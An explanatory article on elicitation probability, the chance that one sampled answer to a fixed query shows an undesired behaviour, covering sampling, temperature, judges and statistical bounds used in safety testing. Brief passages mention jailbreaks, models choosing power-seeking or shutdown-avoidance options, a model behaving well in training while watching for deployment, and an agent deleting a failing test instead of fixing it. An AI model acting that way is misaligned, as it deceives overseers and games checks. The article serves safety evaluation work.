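# Elicitation probability: measuring how likely a query is to draw an undesired behaviour from a language model

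## How language models produce answers and how they are tested

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to generate answers piece by piece. The model picks each piece partly at random, so the same question, sent twice, can produce two different answers. Usually only the wording differs, but occasionally the substance does too. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request the first time and give instructions the second time. The elicitation probability is the chance that one answer to a fixed question shows some behaviour the tester cares about, such as giving instructions for a weapon.

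Researchers use "query" to mean everything the model receives before it starts to answer: the user's message, any earlier turns of the conversation, and any system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation). Changing any part of this makes a new query, which may have a different probability of drawing the undesired behaviour.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

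Models read and write text in tokens, which are chunks such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. With GPT-4's vocabulary, for example, "123" can be one token, two or three (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*).

Given the query and whatever it has written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This is the next-token distribution. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer ends. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, which Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, write in this form, with x for the query and y₁ to yₘ for the tokens of the response:

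P(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot how to open the padlock on a neighbour's shed. For the first token, the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.96, "Take" 0.03 and "Well" 0.01. After "Take", the probability of "a" is 0.5, then of "tension" 0.4, then of "wrench" 0.9. The answer therefore begins "Take a tension wrench" with probability 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.0054, or about once in 185 tries.

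Any particular full-length answer is very improbable, including any particular refusal. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. Testers therefore rarely want the probability of one exact text. A behaviour such as "explains how to open the padlock" covers an enormous number of texts, and its probability is the sum of theirs. Nobody can compute that sum directly because, as Scholten and colleagues note, the number of possible responses soon exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. In practice, testers learn about the distribution by sampling responses from it and examining them.

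Random sampling means drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability, and a complete response drawn this way is called a sampled output. A setting called temperature (T) changes these probabilities before each draw. It divides the model's raw token scores by T, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one. At temperature 1, the response to the padlock query starts with the token "Take" 3% of the time. This falls to about 0.1% at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 14% at temperature 2. An elicitation probability therefore depends on the model and its sampling settings as well as the query.

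Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It is the limit of lowering the temperature towards zero, and in principle it gives each query one fixed output. For the padlock query, that output always starts with "Sorry", so a test using greedy decoding would miss the 3%. In practice, even greedy outputs vary slightly. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran four mid-sized models five times each on 876 harmful queries at temperature 0, and 5–12% of the queries, depending on the model, got different verdicts across the five runs. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the graphics processors and to inconsistent grading.

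A higher temperature does not always make rare bad answers more common, although it does for "Take". In Larsen's data, verdicts varied more as the temperature rose, but the models complied least often at temperature 1.0, perhaps because some of the outputs were too incoherent to help anyone.

### The single-answer safety test

Developers train chat models to turn down certain requests, and an answer that does so is called a refusal. A jailbreak is a query written to get around that training and obtain harmful help. Testing a model requires deciding whether each output shows the behaviour in question. The rule for deciding is called the behaviour indicator, which gives 1 for yes and 0 for no. The judge that applies this rule can be a person, a simple program that looks for a keyword, or (most often now) another language model. Some judges use more than two grades. Larsen's judge sorted outputs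 into refusals, partial answers and full compliance, and a tester who wants a yes or no from such a scale must choose which grades count as yes.

In the usual safety test, evaluators collect queries that a model should refuse, get an answer to each, and mark it pass or fail. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which the AI developer Anthropic published alongside a model in August 2025, describes its single-turn tests as assessing one response to a user query. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still uses this format, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. It reports that 94.67% of queries drew a harmless response from the model without a system prompt, and 99.53% with the system prompt used on the company's website. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies mainly on a similar measure, a "safe completion rate" computed over deliberately difficult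 conversations.

Asking each query once is a sensible way to estimate the average failure rate over a broad population of queries. A tester with a budget for a thousand answers will generally get a better estimate by asking a thousand different queries once each than by asking a hundred queries ten times each. But the marks can mislead people who use them to judge individual queries, because one answer doesn't show how often a query would draw a failure.

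Suppose the padlock query has an elicitation probability of 3%. A tester who sends it once has a 97% chance of seeing a refusal and recording a pass. If 2,000 users then send the same query, about 60 of them will get instructions. A query that never elicits instructions would pass 100% of the time, so a single pass gives almost no reason to think the probability is zero rather than 3%. Even a query that elicits instructions half the time would pass half of such tests. A single fail is more informative because it rules out a probability of zero, but the model could still fail on that query every time or only once in a thousand.

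With one sampled output, the measured failure rate of a query can only be 0 or 1. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes this point and reports that, for several models, a large majority of queries showed no failures under shallow testing. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) adds that a query with no observed failures can still have a failure probability above zero.

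Larsen found that, at temperature 1.0 and with everything else held fixed, between 13% and 24% of the queries received more than one verdict across five outputs. That range overstates how often safety was at stake, since a change from refusal to partial answer counts as much as a change to full compliance. Larsen also found that, for Llama 3.1 8B at this temperature, a single output agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 90.3% of the time. But agreement with the usual verdict is a poor guide to rare failures. A query that draws nineteen refusals and one set of instructions would count as a refusal, and nineteen of its twenty outputs would agree with that verdict.

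Sampling more outputs per query reveals more queries that can draw harmful output. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave the same Llama model 313 harmful queries, none of them jailbreaks. Five of the queries (1.6%) drew harmful output when the model gave one greedy answer to each, and 74% did so at least once when 10,000 outputs were sampled for each. Some of those 74% may reflect the judge's mistakes, because a rare misjudgement is more likely to occur somewhere in 10,000 outputs than in one. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, so the percentages may not carry over to current models. Still, the gap is too wide to assume that the model handles a query safely because its greedy answer was harmless.

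Developers sometimes run each test query more than once. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a test of malicious coding requests with 61 queries, each run ten times. The model refused in 89% of runs, which leaves about 67 of 610 without a refusal. The overall rate doesn't show how those 67 runs were spread across the queries. Perhaps about seven queries failed nearly every time, in which case the developer has seven specific problems to fix. Or perhaps all 61 failed about one time in nine, in which case a user who was refused could succeed by repeating the request. The ten results for each query would distinguish these cases, but averaging across all the queries loses that information.

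Low probabilities matter because language models are used so heavily. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. If a model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful output, it will produce one such output a day on average. A test of a few thousand answers would almost certainly contain none. Anthropic's plain-language account of the same research, also titled *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives the example of a jailbreak that fails in thousands of test attempts but succeeds somewhere in a million real ones.

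### Where the idea came from

The practice of measuring tiny probabilities query by query began in research on capabilities. Small language models tend to score zero on hard tasks, but scores rise sharply past a certain model size. Researchers called these sudden gains "emergent abilities". Hu and colleagues suspected that part of the suddenness came from coarse measurement. An ordinary test gives a score of zero both to a model that solves a problem once in 100,000 tries and to a model ten times worse. By sampling many answers to each problem, they found success rates of around one in 100,000 in small models, and these rates rose steadily with model size. They described the limitation of ordinary tests as one of resolution, the smallest difference in probability that a test can detect.

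A year later, Scholten and colleagues made a similar argument about safety. Much of their evidence concerned unlearning, in which developers alter a trained model so that it no longer reveals particular information. Evaluators had been checking the altered models with greedy decoding, and the information seemed to be gone, but random sampling recovered most of it. The researchers concluded that an evaluation should judge the whole distribution of outputs, because most applications sample from that distribution and a rare leak can do as much damage as a frequent one.

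In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, defined a query's elicitation probability as the probability that an output sampled from it shows a specific behaviour. They needed a measure that could be informative even when no test had failed. A single output either shows the behaviour or does not, but the probability varies continuously, so two queries that both passed can still differ in risk. The pattern of those differences can support a forecast for a larger set of queries. Angell and colleagues call the same quantity "query-risk" when the behaviour is harmful output, and some researchers call it a prompt's failure probability.

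### Two other meanings of "elicit"

The word "elicit" can cause confusion with two other lines of work. In one, researchers ask a model to state its confidence, for example by adding "I am 80% sure" to an answer. Larsen cites research on this, including a finding that models can estimate the probability that their own answers are correct, but notes that it concerns factual accuracy and may or may not carry over to refusals. An elicitation probability also comes from the distribution that produces the outputs, not from any confidence stated in their text. A model asked how likely it is to explain the padlock might guess well, but the way to check would be to sample the padlock query many times and count how often the model gives the explanation.

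The other is capability elicitation, the attempt to find out the most a model can do. Testers may rewrite the query until something works, retrain the model on the task, or use a "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the training to refuse. In a test from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 card, the model had to run a simulated influence campaign on social media. The helpful-only variant fell well short of the skill needed to run one on its own, and the ordinary version kept refusing. The first result concerns capability, while the second concerns how the released model behaves when asked. A model could be highly capable of something and still have an elicitation probability near zero for every query people actually send.

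Capability elicitation changes the query or the model to find a success, while an elicitation probability is measured with both fixed. According to Jones and colleagues, testers who use such a search to look for rare failures can find behaviour too rare to matter in use. They can also miss behaviour that ordinary users would encounter, because the search did not cover the conditions that produce it.

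## Defining elicitation probability

Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability with a short formula. With some subscripts removed, it reads:

p(x) = E[1{B(o) = 1}], o ~ D(x)

Here x is the query and D(x) is the distribution of the model's outputs for it. "~" means "drawn at random from", so o is one sampled output. B is the behaviour indicator, and 1{B(o) = 1} equals 1 when the output shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. E is the expectation, the average over all possible outputs weighted by their probabilities. The average of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 equals the probability that it is 1, so p(x) is the probability that one sampled output shows the behaviour.

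The same quantity can also be written as a sum over every possible output:

p(x) = Σ P(o | x) × B(o)

Suppose that the padlock query had only four possible answers: two refusals with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.36, a set of instructions with 0.03, and a vague remark about locks with 0.01. B gives 1 to the instructions and 0 to the other three, so p(x) = 0.03. Although B scores each answer as either 0 or 1, p(x) can take any value between 0 and 1 because it is the sum of the probabilities of the answers that score 1. If further training lowered the probability of the instructions to 0.029, p(x) would also fall to 0.029, even though B would score all four answers as before.

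Angell and colleagues write the behaviour indicator as a function of both the query and the output. The query is needed because some outputs can't be judged alone. For example, "Yes, half a litre is enough" is harmless in reply to a question about soup but may be harmful in reply to one about poison.

### What a tester has to fix

A statement such as "p = 0.03" means little until the tester specifies the model, the query, the sampling settings and B. Naming the model's family is not enough, because models in the same family can behave differently. In the repeated-sampling test by Angell and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B gave at least one harmful output to 99.5% of the queries, compared with 74% for the larger Llama 3.1 8B. Developers also update models without renaming them, so a careful tester records the exact version. The query includes its wording and the system prompt, and even a paraphrase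 can change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

The effect of temperature is hard to predict. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* treats the failure probability as a function of model, query and temperature. For Google's small Gemma 3N E4B, the average failure rate on one set of queries rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. On another set, the failure rates of the same model and two others barely changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8, while that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B fell from about 8% to 3%. That fall may have little to do with safety, because the study counted incoherent text as a failure, and 6.1% of GPT-OSS's outputs at temperature 0 were incoherent.

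A limit on output length also affects the measured probability. Larsen stopped every output at 512 tokens. A test with that limit would miss harmful content that starts at token 600, after a long preamble. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so a tight limit could end the output before any answer appears.

### When the probability is exactly zero or one

Plain random sampling never rules out a token completely. The model gives each token v a score s(v), and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, where T is the temperature and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary:

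q(v) = exp(s(v)/T) / Σ exp(s(u)/T)

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a vocabulary of three tokens that score 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1, the formula gives them probabilities of about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. At temperature 0.1, the lowest-scoring token's probability falls to about one in ten trillion but stays above zero, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every finite sequence of tokens has a positive probability, as long as it fits within the length limit and the computer doesn't round a tiny value to zero.

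Under plain sampling, therefore, every query has some chance of drawing any behaviour that a text of permitted length can show. This makes it more useful to ask how likely a model is to give a harmful answer than whether it ever could. For one query about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer with probability 5 × 10⁻¹². If people sent that query a billion times a day, the model would give a harmful answer about once every 200 days.

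Many systems modify plain sampling by discarding unlikely tokens before each draw, which is called truncation, and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (a different p from the elicitation probability).

For the padlock query, top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps only "Sorry" as a first token, since its probability is 0.96, so no answer can begin with "Take". But the model might still write "Sorry to hear you're locked out" and then explain how to open the lock. The elicitation probability drops to zero only if truncation rules out every response that shows the behaviour. Truncation can also raise the elicitation probability slightly. For example, top-k sampling with k = 2 removes "Well" and raises the probability of "Take"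 from 0.03 to about 0.0303.

Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran five open models over human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles and checked whether each token the writer had chosen would have survived truncation. Keeping the top 50 tokens excluded 8.1% of the writers' choices, and top-p sampling at 0.9 excluded 8.0%. Common settings therefore remove some tokens that people use in ordinary writing, as well as nonsense. These percentages don't measure how often truncation blocks a harmful answer, because harmful text from a model need not resemble human prose.

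Temperature alone removes no tokens, but Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that software libraries can truncate the distribution by default. A tester who only sets the temperature to 1 may therefore be unknowingly measuring a truncated distribution. Larsen switched off both top-k and top-p sampling and reported doing so.

Greedy decoding is the most extreme truncation. It leaves the query with only one possible output, so p(x) must be 0 or 1. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a toolkit for privacy audits, gives the same result for the probability that a model reproduces an exact text.

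Greedy decoding can miss text that a model has a substantial chance of producing under sampling. In an example from *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), the researchers gave a model the start of a text and checked whether it would continue with the original wording. At one point the correct token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose another token and never returned to the original, which a greedy test would report as a probability of 0. With top-k sampling at k = 40 and temperature 1, the model reproduced the whole passage with a probability of 16.2%.

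On real hardware, even greedy decoding can leave p(x) between 0 and 1. Larsen compared five greedy outputs for each query and found that all five were identical for 73.4% of queries with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. One cause is that servers process several users' queries in a batch, and the make-up of the batch can slightly change the arithmetic. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* retested 55 cases in which a safety verdict had seemed to change with the batch. The change recurred in 22 of them under the standard software, and in none with a setting that makes results independent of the batch. Such changes affected only an estimated 0.16% of the full test set.

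### Refusals that change with seed and temperature

Larsen's study, first posted in December 2025, measured how much refusals depend on temperature and on the random seed, the number that starts the software's random number generator. A definition of p(x) should fix the temperature but not the seed, because the elicitation probability averages over all outputs and fixing the seed would select only one.

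The four models answered the 876 harmful queries at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) with five seeds per temperature, which gave 20 outputs per query for each model and 70,080 in total. Larsen computed a Safety Stability Index for each query, which is the share of its 20 outputs that received the most common of the judge's three labels. An index of 1 means that all 20 outputs received the same label, and Larsen called a query unstable if its index was below 0.8.

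| Model | Mean stability index | Queries with more than one label | Unstable queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 12.0% |

The index measures consistency, not safety. A query that draws full compliance 20 times out of 20 gets a perfect score, and Gemma, the most stable of the four models, also refused least often. Readers also cannot calculate an elicitation probability from the index alone. One request for copyrighted material drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, which gives an index of 0.55. The estimated probability is 7/20, or 0.35, for full compliance and 18/20, or 0.90, for at least partial help. Both estimates are averages over four temperatures, each of which has its own p(x).

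Larsen advises testers to sample at least three outputs per query, and at least ten before making decisions about deployment. Larsen bases this advice on how often a small sample gives the same majority label as all 20 outputs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from one output matched the majority label of all 20 for 92.5% of queries. The match rate was 95.1% with three outputs and 97.8% with ten.

Extra outputs improve this kind of agreement mainly for queries near the borderline. If the model refuses a query 70% of the time and otherwise answers in full, one output matches the usual verdict 70% of the time, and the majority of three matches it 78% of the time. If a query draws instructions once in a thousand tries, one output already matches the usual verdict 99.9% of the time, but the chance of seeing a failure is only 0.3% with three outputs and 1% with ten. Larsen's full set of 20 would contain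 no failure 98% of the time, and the query would then be recorded as perfectly stable.

### What counts as the behaviour

The choice of B can change the probability as much as the choice of model. In an experiment on dangerous chemicals, Jones and colleagues used three versions of B. The first counted only one exact sentence of instructions. The second measured the probability of an informative keyword at its place in that sentence, given the preceding words. The third counted any output that contained the keyword anywhere, as a stand-in for useful instructions. A tester can calculate the first two from token probabilities without sampling, but the first misses the same instructions worded differently.

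For the padlock query, the probability is 0.0054 if B includes only answers that begin "Take a tension wrench", and at least 0.03 if it includes all useful instructions. A rule that matches any answer containing the word "wrench" could give a higher number still, because it would also count refusals such as "Sorry, I can't explain how to use a tension wrench".

When a judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, B needs a threshold. Angell and colleagues used a judge with five possible scores from 0 to 1 and counted an output as harmful if it scored 0.75 or above. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, they required scores of at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and the coherence of the text. Lowering a threshold cannot reduce p(x), because every output that counted before still counts.

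Comparisons between models also depend on this choice. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* applied three definitions of failure to the same outputs from two models, with 100 outputs for each of 90 queries at temperature 0. The figures are averages over the queries.

| Outputs that count as failures | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
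| Harmful | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Harmful, or should have refused and did not | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or incoherent | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma failed more often under every definition, by a factor of 2.5 to 11 depending on the definition. Larsen's results also depended on how partial answers were counted. With three labels, 24.9% of queries had mixed results on average. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals.

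B can be any rule a computer can carry out, including one that queries another model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of defining "writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, shown the code and asked whether it contains bugs, ends its response with "yes". This makes a vague behaviour precise, but the resulting number is the probability that GPT-4 answers "yes", and that answer may be wrong.

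### Conversations and agents

A query includes any earlier turns, so the definition already covers the model's next reply in a conversation. Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt, generating 100,000 of them for assistants with various jobs and personalities. They paired these prompts with multiple-choice questions and measured the probability that the model would choose an option such as seeking power or avoiding a shutdown. They caution that the answers might not reflect what the model does in more open-ended situations.

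The probability that a behaviour appears somewhere in a future conversation is harder to define. What the user writes next depends on what the model has just written, so the tester has to specify how the user behaves. Angell and colleagues propose a simulated user for this, but their experiments cover only single replies. The resulting probability would depend on both the model and the simulated user, so a more persistent user could raise it without any change to the model.

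An AI agent, which acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, raises the same difficulty. Suppose a tester wants the probability that a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. The query would be the instructions and the starting files, the output would be the agent's whole series of actions, and B would check whether the test still existed at the end. The tester would need to restore the same files before every run. If the agent could search the live web, the search results might differ between runs, so the tester would need to either freeze them or treat them as another source of randomness.

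A reasoning model's output consists of a chain of reasoning followed by an answer, so the definition must specify whether B applies to both or to the answer alone. If B covers only the answer, p(x) still averages over every chain of reasoning the model might write first.

### Probability over outputs and probability over inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a quantity that is easy to confuse with elicitation probability. They used greedy decoding, so each input had one fixed output, and drew the inputs at random. Their target was the probability that a random input x makes the model M produce a particular token t:

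Pr[M(x) = t], x ~ 𝒟

Here 𝒟 is a distribution over inputs, whereas D(x) in the earlier formula is a distribution over outputs. Averaging p(x) over random queries gives the overall failure rate. Under greedy decoding every p(x) is 0 or 1, so this rate is the fraction of inputs that trigger the behaviour. Wu and Hilton estimated this fraction for a behaviour consisting of one token.

Each approach can miss something that the other would find. The input-side measure with greedy decoding would count the padlock query as safe, because its most probable answer is a refusal. Measuring p(x) for a thousand ordinary queries would not reveal a model that misbehaves only in response to a certain unusual phrase. One concern at ARC, where Wu and Hilton did the work, is a model of this second kind, which behaves well in training while looking for signs that training is over. A tester could design an input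 distribution broad enough to include such signs, if only rarely, and then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic.

Wu and Hilton's experiments used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of unrelated English words. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities, and kept target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. At the bottom of that range, the "true" probability is rough because it is based on about four occurrences. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of these events.

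The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs more likely to trigger the token and reweights the results to correct for the change. Methods that fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated from it did less well, though still better than random sampling. ARC remains interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the behaviour, and in some cases the search is hopeless. ARC also acknowledges that single-token outputs are unrealistic, since a developer worried about one token could block it with a filter.

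*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) studies the same problem, again with greedy decoding and small models. Parulekar and Liu objected to how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. The original score becomes infinite when a method estimates a probability of exactly zero, which importance sampling often does for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting the estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment required the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu's replacement score stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

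The same work also introduced an estimation method that uses the model's internal values and approaches the rare event in stages. It begins with a population of typical internal states and keeps those closest to producing the target token. It then copies those states, varies them slightly and repeats the selection with a stricter cutoff. If one in ten states passes each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. The accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution matches the model's real internal states.

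When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, the new method beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method could score better than the new one, because it tends to overestimate.

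## Estimating the probability by counting sampled outputs

The simplest way to estimate p(x) is to send the same query many times and count how often the undesired behaviour appears. The tester draws n independent outputs under fixed settings, has the judge mark each one 1 or 0, and divides the number of hits (outputs marked 1) by n. If 27 of 1,000 answers to the padlock query give instructions, the estimate is 2.7%. Counting needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on any model a tester can query. The estimate is also unbiased, meaning that it would average p(x) over many repetitions of the test, however small n is.

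### How far off the estimate is likely to be

Each mark is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the mean of the squared mark is also p. The variance, which is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent marks add up, so the number of hits h has variance np(1 − p). Dividing h by n divides its variance by n²:

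Var(h/n) = p(1 − p)/n

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. For the padlock query, with p = 0.03 and n = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.0054, so roughly two-thirds of tests of this size would give an estimate between 2.5% and 3.5%.

An error of half a percentage point is small beside 3% but enormous beside 0.01%. For rare behaviours the relative error, the standard error divided by p, is more useful:

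√(p(1 − p)/n) / p ≈ 1/√(np)

Since np is the expected number of hits, the precision depends almost entirely on how many hits the tester collects. Ten hits give a relative error of about 32%, and a hundred hits give 10%. Collecting a hundred hits takes about a million outputs at p = 10⁻⁴ and a hundred million at p = 10⁻⁶.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* gives an example in which drawing and judging 50 answers to each of 225 queries would cost about $0.95. At that rate, a million answers to one query would cost about $84, and a million to each of 313 queries would cost about $26,000. The example assumes answers of 300 tokens and a price of about five cents per million tokens, and large models cost far more.

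### Exact intervals and the rule of three

Testers commonly express the uncertainty as the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. This works badly when there are few hits. With no hits, the estimate and its calculated standard error are both zero, so the interval contains only zero, even though the tester has not proved that p = 0.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, avoids this by working directly from the binomial distribution, the exact distribution of the number of hits. For a 95% interval, the upper end is the value of p at which a count as low as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the value at which a count as high as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. Scholten and colleagues give the standard formula, which in slightly different notation reads:

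Q(α/2; h, n − h + 1) ≤ p ≤ Q(1 − α/2; h + 1, n − h)

Here α is 0.05 for a 95% interval, and Q(q; a, b) is the point below which a fraction q of the probability lies in a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Most statistics software can compute Q. With no hits, the lower end is zero. The interval contains the true p in at least 95% of tests, often somewhat more, so it tends to be slightly too wide.

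| Hits in 10,000 outputs | Estimate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 100 | 10⁻² | 8.1 × 10⁻³ to 1.2 × 10⁻² |

Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 outputs per query. They give the interval for ten hits in a footnote, but misprint its upper end as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is below the lower end.

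When there are no hits, a tester usually wants only an upper bound, and there is a shortcut for it. The chance of seeing no hits in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. (The table has 3.7 instead of 3 because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

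A hundred refusals in a row therefore show, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 3%, which is just low enough to rule out the padlock query's true value. Showing that p is below one in a million takes about three million outputs without a hit. One hit would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

### Stopping after a set number of hits

A tester who doesn't know p can't choose n sensibly. A thousand outputs are more than enough for a query with p = 0.3, but will almost certainly contain no hits for one with p = 10⁻⁵. Hu and colleagues, who wanted to measure success rates as low as one in 100,000, fixed the number of hits instead. In their method, PassUntil, they check each output as it arrives and stop after r hits. If that takes K outputs, the estimate of p is r/K.

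The relative error is then about 1/√r for any small p, and the expected number of outputs is r/p. This doesn't reduce the number of outputs needed for a given precision, since a 10% error still takes about a hundred hits, but the tester doesn't have to guess p to decide how many outputs to sample. A hundred hits take about 330 outputs when p = 0.3 and about a million when p = 10⁻⁴.

To save computation, Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2, which gives very rough estimates for a single query. With r = 1 and p = 10⁻⁴, the first hit comes between output 253 and output 36,900 in 95% of runs, so the estimates in those runs range from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻³.

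These estimates are also too high on average. Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of p that makes the observed result most probable, but such estimates can be biased. In the example, the average of 1/K over many runs is about nine times the true p, because a few early hits produce very large values. With r = 2, the average estimate is about twice the true p. Averaging over many queries reduces the scatter but not this bias. For r of 2 or more, (r − 1)/(K − 1) is an unbiased estimate.

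Counting becomes impractical as p approaches zero. At p = 10⁻⁹, the first hit takes a billion outputs on average. Hu and colleagues therefore set a limit of around 100,000 outputs per problem. A run that reaches this limit without a hit gives only an upper bound on p, about 3 × 10⁻⁵ by the rule of three. They also restrict the method to tasks where random guessing scores zero. On a question with four options, a random guess passes a quarter of the time, so the run would usually stop before measuring anything of interest.

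### What greedy decoding missed

Scholten and colleagues used the upper Clopper–Pearson bound itself as a safety measure. They drew 1,024 outputs per query and computed a one-sided bound with α = 0.01, so the bound holds with 99% confidence. Even a query with no undesired outputs gets a bound of about 0.45%. The confidence applies to each query separately, so in a set of 100 queries one bound might well be too low.

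One of their tests used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had altered to forget the Harry Potter books. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. With greedy decoding, the model seemed to have lost this knowledge, but the upper bound on the probability of a leak exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. With 1,024 outputs, a bound above 10% requires about 80 leaks. The bounds were therefore high because the model leaked the answers to those questions in roughly 8% or more of its outputs, not merely because the sample was small.

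They found the same pattern with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of test queries, and three small models from 2023 and 2024. The models generally looked robust under greedy decoding, but sampling showed that none of them was. All of these tests used top-p sampling at 0.9 and outputs of only 64 or 128 tokens, so they may have missed some leaks.

Scholten and colleagues also give a bound for judges that return a score between 0 and 1. It limits the probability that a score exceeds x, for every x at once:

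Pr(score > x) ≤ (share of the n outputs scoring above x) + √(ln(1/α)/(2n))

A bound that covers every threshold at once is loose when the behaviour is rare. With 1,024 outputs and α = 0.01, the added term is 4.7%, so the bound can never be lower than that. This is about ten times the 0.45% bound from a yes-or-no judge that finds no instances of the behaviour in the same number of outputs. Reducing the added term to 0.1% would take 2.3 million outputs, whereas a yes-or-no judge could support a 0.1% bound with about 4,600 outputs if none showed the behaviour. For rare behaviours, it is better to choose a threshold in advance and count the outputs that meet it.

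### The most revealing of k outputs

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, objected that Scholten and colleagues had measured leakage one output at a time, although a user who wants the forgotten information can keep asking. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k outputs. If the judge gives only yes-or-no scores, this is the probability of at least one leak in k tries, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which for a single query can be calculated from p alone. With graded scores, leak@k depends on the whole distribution of scores, so it provides information that an average does not.

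A tester could estimate leak@k by drawing k outputs and taking the highest score, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw a larger number n and average over every possible subset of k. For a yes-or-no judge and c leaks among the n outputs, this gives:

leak@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n, so the fraction is the share of these choices that contain no leak. With 2 leaks in 200 outputs and k = 10, the estimate is 9.8%. Putting the estimated p of 1% into 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ is simpler and gives 9.6%, but this method's estimates are slightly too low on average.

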